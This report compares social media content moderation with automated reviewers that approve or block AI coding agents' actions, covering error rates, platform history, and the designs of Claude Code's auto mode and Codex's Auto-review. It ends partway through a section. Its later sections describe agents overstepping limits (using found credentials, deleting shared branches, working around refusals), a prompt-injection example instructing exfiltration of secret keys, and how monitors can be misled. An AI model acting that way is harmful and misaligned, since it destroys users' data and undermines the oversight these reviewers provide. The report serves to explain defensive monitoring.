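# What Platform Content Moderation Teaches About Automated Review of AI Agent Actions

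## Reviewing posts and reviewing agent actions

Content moderation means deciding whether posts and accounts break a platform's rules, and acting on those that do. On the large social media platforms, people once made nearly all of these decisions, but software has taken over a growing share. Platforms first used classifiers, which are models that assign an item to a category, often with a score for how likely it is to break a rule. More recently, they have begun using large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

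Developers of AI agents have begun a similar handover. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Until recently, the person using the agent approved its riskier actions one at a time. Increasingly, an automated system called an action reviewer decides whether to allow or block them instead.

Reviewing posts and reviewing agent actions both involve applying written rules to a stream of items too large for people to read, in order to find the small share that would do harm. Content moderation is well over a decade older, so platforms' experience is useful, but how much of it applies to agents depends on how the two jobs differ. Following a single post and a single action through their checks shows some of the differences.

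### The path of a post

TikTok described its review process to California's attorney general in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). When a user uploads a video, automated systems examine its images, title, description and sound before anyone else can watch it.

One of these checks is matching. Software computes a hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of an image or clip, and compares it with the hashes of known banned material. This lets a platform recognise a copy without storing the original (Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). TikTok uses hash lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation to detect child sexual abuse imagery. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps "banks" of images and videos on which its human reviewers have already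 ruled. Some banks hold permitted material, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that examines Meta's moderation decisions.

Matching works only on material that somebody has already judged, so platforms need a classifier for anything new. A hate speech classifier, for instance, gives each post a score between 0 and 1. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer (Meta, 2022). This decision requires a threshold, the score above which a system acts on a post automatically or passes it on. In an example from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the system removes posts that score above 0.99 and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. TikTok reserves automatic removal for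 the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity, and passes other suspect videos to its moderators, who either take them down or let them go up.

Two Facebook managers, King and Gotimer (2020), explained in *How We Review Content* that software ranks the posts waiting for human review by how fast they are spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is. A mild insult that hardly anyone has seen may therefore wait a long time for a reviewer, or never get one.

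A video that passes the first check can be reviewed again. Other users may report it, or TikTok's systems may send it to a moderator simply because it has drawn a lot of views. When TikTok removes a video, it notifies the uploader, gives a reason and offers an appeal. Moderators decide the appeal and can restore the video.

Over 96% of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. This figure doesn't measure how much violating content those systems missed.

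### The path of an agent's action

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, works out a pattern that fits the old ones and issues a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's incident log. A person or an automated check can still block the command before it runs, though the time to do so is usually very short.

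Most actions never need that decision. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project folder, where the programmer can check the changes later. Commands to the operating system, web requests and changes outside the folder go to a reviewer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar boundary called a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent may read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands. The agent must request approval to do anything beyond it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a setting determines whether that request goes to the user or to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the sandbox stays the same either way.

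*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the action reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three. The ratios vary with the task and the sandbox setup, but the count gives a fair idea of how few decisions are left for a person.

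Developers stopped asking users to approve each action because the approval requests had largely stopped working as a check. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, the prompts also kept users from starting a large task and walking away, because the agent kept stopping for approval.

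When TikTok blocks a video, it notifies the person who made it, who can object. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the refusal and its reason go to the agent instead, which tries something else. A mistaken block therefore causes little delay, often just a single retry, but the user may never weigh in on it.

A platform that lets a harmful post through also has further chances to catch it, because users report posts and popular videos get a second review. If an agent deletes data, reviewing the command after it has run does not bring the data back.

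### Wrongful blocks, misses and the rates built on them

Both kinds of review can fail in two ways. A wrongful block, or false positive, removes a permitted post or stops a harmless action. A miss, or false negative, leaves up a rule-breaking post or allows a harmful action. The table shows how an imaginary system handles 1,000 items, which could be posts or actions.

| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
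|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or removed | 60 | 20 (wrongful blocks) | 80 |
| Allowed | 40 (misses) | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that break the rules, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system blocked, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of blocked items that did break the rules, here 60 of 80, or 75%. For posts, prevalence can also be a share of views, so one banned video with a million views counts far more than a thousand banned videos that nobody opened.

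People often quote accuracy instead, which is the share of all decisions that were right. The system in the table is 94% accurate even though it let through 40 of the 100 harmful items, and a system that blocked nothing would be 90% accurate. Kayyali warns that when a platform calls a classifier "99% accurate", it may mean accuracy, precision or recall.

Wrongful blocks are also easy to misreport, because they can be measured as a share of everything blocked or of everything harmless. The 20 in the table are a quarter of the first and about 2% of the second. Anthropic uses the second measure for its action reviewer and calls it the false positive rate. Its false negative rate is the fraction of dangerous actions let through, which is one minus recall, or 40% in the table.

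The choice of measure matters a great deal when harmful items are rare. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 items break the rules and that the system's recall and false positive rate are unchanged, at 60% and about 2%. It catches six of the ten harmful items and wrongly blocks about 22 of the 990 harmless ones. Precision therefore drops from 75% to roughly 21%, which means nearly four in five blocks are mistakes.

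The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the 97% approval rate for permission prompts. If 97 out of 100 prompts concerned harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. It interprets the rate as a sign of habit partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. That difference is suggestive, but judging a plan is different from judging a single command, and the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were careless or had little to refuse.

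The threshold determines how a system trades one kind of error for the other. Lowering it in the imaginary system might block 80 of the 100 harmful items, along with 80 harmless ones, raising recall to 80% and reducing precision to 50%. TSPA notes that a platform may choose its threshold by the rate of false positives it will accept, or by how many posts its reviewers have time to read. A platform that cuts its review staff may therefore move its threshold even if the posts haven't changed.

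### Three meanings of "automated"

When a platform calls its moderation automated, it may mean that software flags suspect posts and a person rules on them, that software also makes the rulings, or that software decides users' appeals as well.

Until the summer of 2021, TikTok's software flagged suspect uploads and a member of the safety team confirmed each violation. TikTok (2021) then announced that it would begin automatically removing some types of video at upload, without that confirmation. The company was now automating some decisions as well as detection, but an outsider who knew only that it "used automation" would not have noticed the change.

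During the war in Gaza, a user posted footage of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital. Meta's systems removed the post based on a classifier score and rejected the user's appeal in the same way, with no human review at either stage. The Oversight Board later overturned the removal.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, distinguishes between detecting a post, deciding to restrict it, and handling a complaint about that decision. A platform that restricts a post must tell the user about any automated means it used to make the decision, and whether such means detected the post (Article 17). The rules for complaints are stricter, because qualified staff must supervise the decisions and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means" (Article 20).

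Platforms file a statement of reasons for each restriction in a public database. The form, specified in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, requires them to say whether detection was automated and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. It has no field for appeals. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements over 180 days in 2026, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. The data cover 367 platforms, and unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common grounds for restriction, so the figures are a poor guide to any one social network.

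The same distinctions apply to agents, though a little awkwardly. In Codex, detection happens at the sandbox boundary. An action that crosses it triggers a review, and the action reviewer makes the decision. Appeals have no exact equivalent. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if there is no user to ask.

From here on, this report focuses mainly on automated decisions and automated appeals, because most of the hard questions arise when no person makes the judgement. When only detection is automated, a person still makes that judgement.

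### From the 2010s to 2026

Facebook's moderation began with users reporting posts and staff reading the reports. Human review grew into an industry at the large platforms during the 2010s, and Meta has said that it has over 15,000 reviewers worldwide. Early automation mostly matched uploads against known material, as with YouTube's Content ID for copyright in 2007 and Microsoft's PhotoDNA for child abuse imagery in 2009. According to Kayyali, classifiers spread quickly after Google began using them on extremist videos in 2017. In August 2020, with the pandemic keeping many of its reviewers at home, Facebook said that automated systems would review content first for all types of violation, as they already did for spam. Language models were adopted gradually. By January 2025 Meta was using them for a second opinion before some removals, and in March 2026 it announced that it would rely on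 more advanced AI and use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. Automated reviewers for agent actions arrived in the same months. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026, and on August 14 Anthropic began making its own reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

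## What happened when platforms replaced human reviewers

Large platforms have twice handed much of their reviewers' work to software fast enough for the effects to appear in published figures. The first time was in spring 2020, when the pandemic sent reviewers home. The second is Meta's switch to large language models, which it announced in March 2026 after spending a year undoing some of its earlier automation. The companies changed other things at the same time in both cases, so the figures don't isolate the effects of replacing reviewers.

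### YouTube in the spring of 2020

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged suspect videos and sent them to human reviewers for a decision. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter.

With far fewer reviewers available, YouTube let its software remove videos on its own, knowing that some of them would be harmless. The alternative was to remove only as much as the remaining staff had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

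YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. That was a record and, by the company's account, more than twice the previous quarter's total. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000. The number of videos YouTube reinstated on appeal rose much faster, from about 41,000 to 161,000, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020). The overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which the platform reversed itself, rose from 25% to 50%.

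The 50% covers only removals that somebody appealed, which were fewer than 3% of the total, so it doesn't show that the software was wrong half the time. YouTube restored 161,000 of the 11.4 million videos it removed, so at least about 1.4% of its removals were mistakes, assuming that its appeal decisions were sound.

The real share was almost certainly higher. About 42% of the removed videos had no views, and uploaders have little reason to contest the removal of a video nobody watched. YouTube also withheld strikes, its formal penalties, for most videos that no person had reviewed, which gave uploaders one less reason to contest removals. Reviewers used to clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, and some videos like these presumably came down in the spring of 2020 because nobody was there to clear them. The number depends on the scores at which the software removed videos, which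 YouTube's post doesn't give.

At the other extreme, if the 50% applied to every removal, 5.7 million removals would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and 3.2 million of the removals were for spam.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that removals became less accurate. Appeals grew roughly in line with removals but succeeded twice as often. Unless YouTube's appeal staff had become more lenient, a larger share of the contested removals were wrong.

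Automation alone doesn't explain that change. In the same weeks that YouTube stopped having people check many flagged videos, it also lowered its threshold for removing videos, which produces more wrongful removals whether people or software do the reviewing. YouTube could have kept its threshold high when its reviewers left, and it would have made fewer wrongful removals but missed more harmful videos.

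### Facebook and Instagram in the same months

Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020 too, but its removals fell in some categories and rose in others. The table uses data from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* to show how many pieces of content the company acted on in the first and second quarters of 2020.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
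| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,000 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million |

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Facebook's vice president for integrity, Rosen (2020), blamed the shortage of reviewers for the drops in the company's actions on suicide, self-injury and child exploitation content. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge this material and to improve the systems that find copies of it. Software evidently didn't make up for their absence, so Facebook probably missed more of this content. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Facebook's actions on suicide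 and self-injury content had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million in the previous quarter, most of which had passed before the reviewers left.

Facebook acted on more hate speech, by contrast, because it had extended its automated detection to more languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese, and improved it in English. The software found 95% of the hate speech that Facebook acted on before any user reported it, up from 89%. This may have been a success for automation, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 22.5 million decisions were wrong, because Facebook had largely stopped hearing appeals. It let users register their disagreement but warned them that it probably wouldn't look at the content again. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) found that appeals had dropped to almost nothing in every category.

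Facebook also stopped measuring the prevalence of nudity and of violent and graphic content. Rosen explained that the company had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. Its actions against violent content on Facebook fell by 40% that quarter, and it could not estimate how much more of this content users were seeing, if any.

Without waiting for an appeal, Facebook did restore 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content and 135,000 that it had removed under its rules on organised hate. These equal about 6% and 3% of the quarter's actions in each category, although Facebook may have removed some of the posts in earlier quarters. Both shares are well above YouTube's 1.4%, but this doesn't show that Facebook's software was worse, because a company that looks for its own mistakes will find more of them than one that waits for uploaders to object.

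Human review was imperfect too. Shortly before the pandemic, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. The moderators removed only about half.

### Meta cuts back its automation

Platforms kept using their emergency automation after the emergency ended. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, recalls arguing in 2020 that the automation should be temporary, and now describes it as a permanent part of how platforms operate.

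In January 2025 Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company's automated scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded its action against large spam attacks. From January 2025, Meta's software would search mainly for illegal material and severe violations, and the company would rely more on user reports for the rest.

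Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It also says that mistakes in the United States halved in one quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

These reductions are less impressive than they look, because Meta was also removing much less. It removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct across Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. A company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistaken removals even if its judgement is no better. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, also objected that Meta's new rules had changed what it counted as a violation,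 so the before-and-after figures probably didn't reflect users' experience.

Precision is harder to improve just by enforcing less. Meta began publishing it at the end of 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* says those percentages correspond to over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months. The next table lists Meta's statements about mistakes alongside its estimates for one kind of harmful content. The last two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the latter of which covers the period up to June 2026.

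| Quarter | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December estimate) | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Q3 2025 | under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | little changed, apart from a bug that briefly doubled wrongful removals | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

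In each report, Meta described prevalence as broadly stable, with a few exceptions. Across the reports, however, the estimated share of Facebook views going to violent and graphic content roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta gave a different explanation for each rise. In early 2025 it cited more sharing of such content and its efforts to reduce mistakes. Later that year it said better reviewer training had changed how people labelled the samples, and in 2026 it cited real-world events. All of these explanations may be true. If the labelling changed, some of the increase is only a change in measurement, and Meta hasn't published a figure that separates that part from any real increase.

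Violent content is also the worst case in these reports. Bullying on Facebook rose only slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, and Meta credited large language models with closing gaps in its enforcement.

But Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Such a count can rise while Meta's official figure stays flat, because that figure covers only views of content that breaks Meta's current rules.

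### The switch to large language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) said that it would make the switch over "the next few years" and would deploy each system only once it performed consistently better than the company's existing methods. People would continue to make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta supported the plan with several test results. In one test, AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. Meta had previously covered about 80 languages, and the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

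The sexual solicitation result is the most useful of these because it compares software with people on both kinds of error. Lowering the threshold alone could not have improved both, so the result suggests that the software reviewed better than people did. However, Meta didn't publish the number of posts in the test, their languages or how it established the right answers. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes the testing as early-stage. The results also mostly concern scams, impersonation and solicitation, where the violation is often a recognisable pattern of behaviour. Good results on scams are weak evidence of how well software handles satire, reclaimed slurs or war footage.

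The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw real potential benefits in the plan, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of human reviewers to horrific material. They asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models performed across cultures and in conflict zones.

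The changeover then went much faster than "the next few years" had implied. By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta was aiming for 90% by the end of 2026. Hutchinson applied that target to content review as a whole, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarise the same Financial Times story, limit it to certain types of content. The narrower version is probably right, since two of the three summaries include that limit and it fits Meta's promise to keep people on the hardest cases. The 50% covers only the work that people were still doing, as classifiers had long been making many of the other decisions.

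Meanwhile, Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May, including some in the integrity teams that handle moderation, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026). *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company later dropped a second round of layoffs because its AI agents had underdelivered. That decision concerned the whole company, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation.

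### The dispute over the results

Users and Meta's own staff have complained about the new arrangement. Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026, citing fraud and deception. They appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal in an automated reply and told them they could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells their case from the New York Times. By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

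Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times had asked about. Either way, the appeals failed to correct the mistakes, but if Meta is right, these cases are not evidence against the language models. In another case, hackers took over the accounts of a woman who had run a Juneteenth group for 17 years, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent in identity documents and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

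*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews with Meta employees that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026. The employees described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI systems that removed harmless posts because they missed nuance, especially outside English. One employee tried to raise problems with other teams and found that those teams no longer existed. An insider in the Financial Times story had also warned that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight.

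These employees can see information that Meta doesn't publish, and their accounts agree on the main points. But the employees are unnamed, may be more critical than their colleagues, and gave no error rates. Someone who handles mistakes all day will see many of them even when the system is improving overall.

Meta responded that its new systems make, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Like the solicitation result, this is a claim to have reduced both kinds of error, and if it is accurate, the models are better reviewers overall than the people they replaced. But Meta has disclosed very little to support the claim. The percentages are relative to human reviewers, and Meta hasn't said how often those reviewers err. If they are wrong in 10 of every 100 removals, 13% fewer mistakes would mean the models are wrong in between eight and nine.

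Meta's average and its employees' complaints about other languages could both be correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of the posts in a test are in major languages, where the models make 20% fewer mistakes than people, and the rest are in smaller languages, where the models make 50% more. If people err equally often in both groups, the models make exactly 13% fewer mistakes overall.

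Meta quoted the same two figures in June and July, then attributed them to its "latest tests" in November. By late June, it had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta didn't say in its November statement which model the figures describe.

The precision figures are better evidence, because Meta bases them on samples of real removals that people have labelled. Between the third quarter of 2025 and June 2026, precision stayed at about 91% on Facebook and rose from above 87% to about 92% on Instagram, while language models took over a large part of the work. So "severely broken" seems too strong for content removals, at least up to June. But Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the measure as a share of the content Meta acted on, so it doesn't count wrongful account bans like the Hansons'. It also doesn't measure how hard mistakes are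 to correct, which was much of what the employees were complaining about.

### Who decides which errors to make, and who finds them

Automation led to over-removal in only some of these cases. After losing reviewers, YouTube removed more content, while Facebook removed less suicide and self-injury content. In 2025 Meta raised its thresholds and switched off some of its software. Wrongful removals then fell and slightly more harmful content got through, which Meta attributed partly to these changes. In each case, the direction of the error depended on how readily the company let software act on its own. The quality of the software determines how severe the tradeoff is, but the company chooses whether to err toward removing too much or too little.

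Losing reviewers also made it harder for platforms to measure their errors, because the people who rule on posts, or colleagues much like them, also decide appeals and label the samples used to estimate error rates. Facebook ran short of all of them at once in 2020, so it has no overturn rate to compare with YouTube's 50%. YouTube has that figure only because it put extra staff on appeals when it automated the rest. A platform that keeps looking for its mistakes can easily appear less accurate than one that has stopped. The evidence of this effect is weaker for 2026, since Meta still publishes precision figures and the signs of trouble come mainly from employees and individual users.

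A developer that replaces the user with an action reviewer faces the same problem. Permission prompts may have been a poor check, but each time a user refused one, the developer had a record of a person disagreeing with the agent. If some of the 713 approvals in OpenAI's illustrative count were mistakes, nobody may find out until someone notices a missing file, unless the developer pays people to check the approvals.

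## How an automated action reviewer works

An action reviewer's mistakes depend partly on what it can read and which rules it applies. Anthropic and OpenAI have published both for their coding agents' review features, called auto mode and Auto-review respectively. Their rules are similar, but the two companies give their reviewers different evidence and different amounts of work.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

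Anthropic designed auto mode to address four risks. An agent may be overeager, for instance by using a password it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared server for a test machine. It may follow instructions planted in a web page or file (prompt injection). Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it described the system. Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, because internal testing had produced real examples of both.

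Claude Code first allows file reads, searches and in-project edits without review, and applies the user's standing rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require the user to check it each time. Auto mode suspends any permission so broad that the agent could run almost anything under it, such as a rule allowing every Python script. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would skip review. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and Anthropic considered most of those permissions too broad in this sense.

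Anthropic's current documentation describes some exceptions. The reviewer does check edits to some files inside the project folder, including Git's own records and Claude Code's settings, because those edits could change what later commands do or what the agent may do. Commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the root of the disk skip the reviewer by default and go to the user. In a terminal, Claude Code refuses the command if the user doesn't respond within two minutes.

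Everything else goes to the reviewer, a language model separate from the agent. In the original design, it first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Most actions therefore need only the first pass, and the second clears most of the harmless actions that the first one stopped, along with a few dangerous ones. The documentation for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, describes much the same arrangement in *Auto Mode*, so the design has spread beyond Anthropic.

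#### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code strips out the agent's messages and its tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose the agent reads a file telling it to send the project's secret keys to some web address, and then tries to do so. The reviewer never sees the file, but it sees secrets going to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block the action.

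This design often leaves the reviewer unable to check facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a computing cluster, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made up its name.

When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. These comparisons support the design, but not strongly, because the test set of real overeager actions had only 52 examples.

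Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing facts. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. Auto mode also checks whether a push (an upload of code to a shared server) is going to a public, private or trusted destination. A separate check scans tool results for signs of prompt injection before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

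#### Rules and authorization

At launch the reviewer had more than 20 rules for blocking actions. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards that protect other people. The list in the current documentation has over 40 entries, some very specific, such as disabling a test that guards a login system. Anthropic has also relaxed one of its original rules, which blocked pushing straight to a project's main branch. Auto mode now allows this by default.

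Some rules are absolute and others give way to the user's wishes. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out the order:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending data out to places that have no business receiving it. Anthropic added this category after launch.
2. Soft denials block destructive actions, such as deleting branches on a shared server, unless something overrides them.
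3. Written exceptions can override a soft denial. The defaults include installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.
4. The user can also override a soft denial by explicitly asking for the action.

The last of these depends on how the reviewer interprets a request. The user has to name both the operation and its target, so asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, which overwrites history on the server, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. The permission normally covers one action, and a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. If the user says not to push anything before a review, the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, although the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

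It is also easy to lose track of what the user authorized when an agent hands part of its task to a helper agent. In the helper's session, the first agent's instructions appear where the user's messages would be, so any action they call for looks authorized. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, each action the helper takes, and the helper's full record when it finishes. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the helper's report, with a warning attached.

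After a block, the agent receives a reason. According to Anthropic's current configuration guide, in most sessions this is now just the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". According to an earlier version of the guide, the model in most sessions scored each action for severity and didn't write an explanation. The second, reasoning pass may therefore no longer work quite as Anthropic first described it.

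Users originally had to switch auto mode on. Recent versions of Claude Code start in it by default on every plan when a person is working in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for American health privacy law. Unattended runs generally start in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

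### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI relies more heavily on the sandbox. *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, Codex's commands have no network access and can change files only in the working folder and temporary directories. The operating system enforces these limits, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works on macOS, Linux and Windows. A model can misread a command that uploads data, but a sandbox with no network access blocks the upload however the command is worded.

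In OpenAI's illustrative count, the reviewer had to judge only about 7% of actions, because the rest stayed inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent can also do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

An action goes to the reviewer when a command needs wider permissions, the sandbox blocks a network connection, or the agent tries to edit files outside the sandbox. The agent also needs approval to visit new websites and make some calls to connected apps. The reviewer is a second Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. Trębacz and colleagues separated the two roles because OpenAI trains the main agent to finish tasks, and it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve.

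OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's documentation, it receives a condensed record of the session that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also do its own read-only lookups, though it rarely does.

The extra evidence helps with questions of fact, such as whether a job the agent wants to cancel belongs to the user. It also exposes the reviewer to the agent's arguments and any planted text. Anthropic's comparison favours withholding this material, but Anthropic ran it on its own model and prompt. OpenAI's published evaluations of Auto-review don't include a similar comparison, so it is unclear which design works better in general.

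The reviewer looks for four main kinds of harm: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords and other credentials, weakening security in a lasting way, and destroying things that are hard to restore. It then weighs the risk against the user's authorization. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user. The policy forbids critical-risk actions even if the user has authorized them, much like a hard denial in Claude Code.

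When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the agent and tells it to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. It tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The action also doesn't run if the review fails or times out, but after a timeout Codex tells the agent that the delay alone doesn't mean the action was unsafe.

Organizations can adapt the policy and add fixed rules. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex connect to certain approved web domains without asking, blocks it from a particular text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also uses the sandbox and Auto-review together for agents that run continuously.

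Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has kept the person as the default reviewer. *权限*, the Chinese version of OpenAI's guide to permissions, recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks, and users of the desktop app must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can choose it. Among OpenAI staff, by contrast, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app by April 2026, measured by the amount of text processed. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review that summer, so some details from April may be out of date.

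### One request in both systems

Suppose again that a programmer asks for help to "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server.

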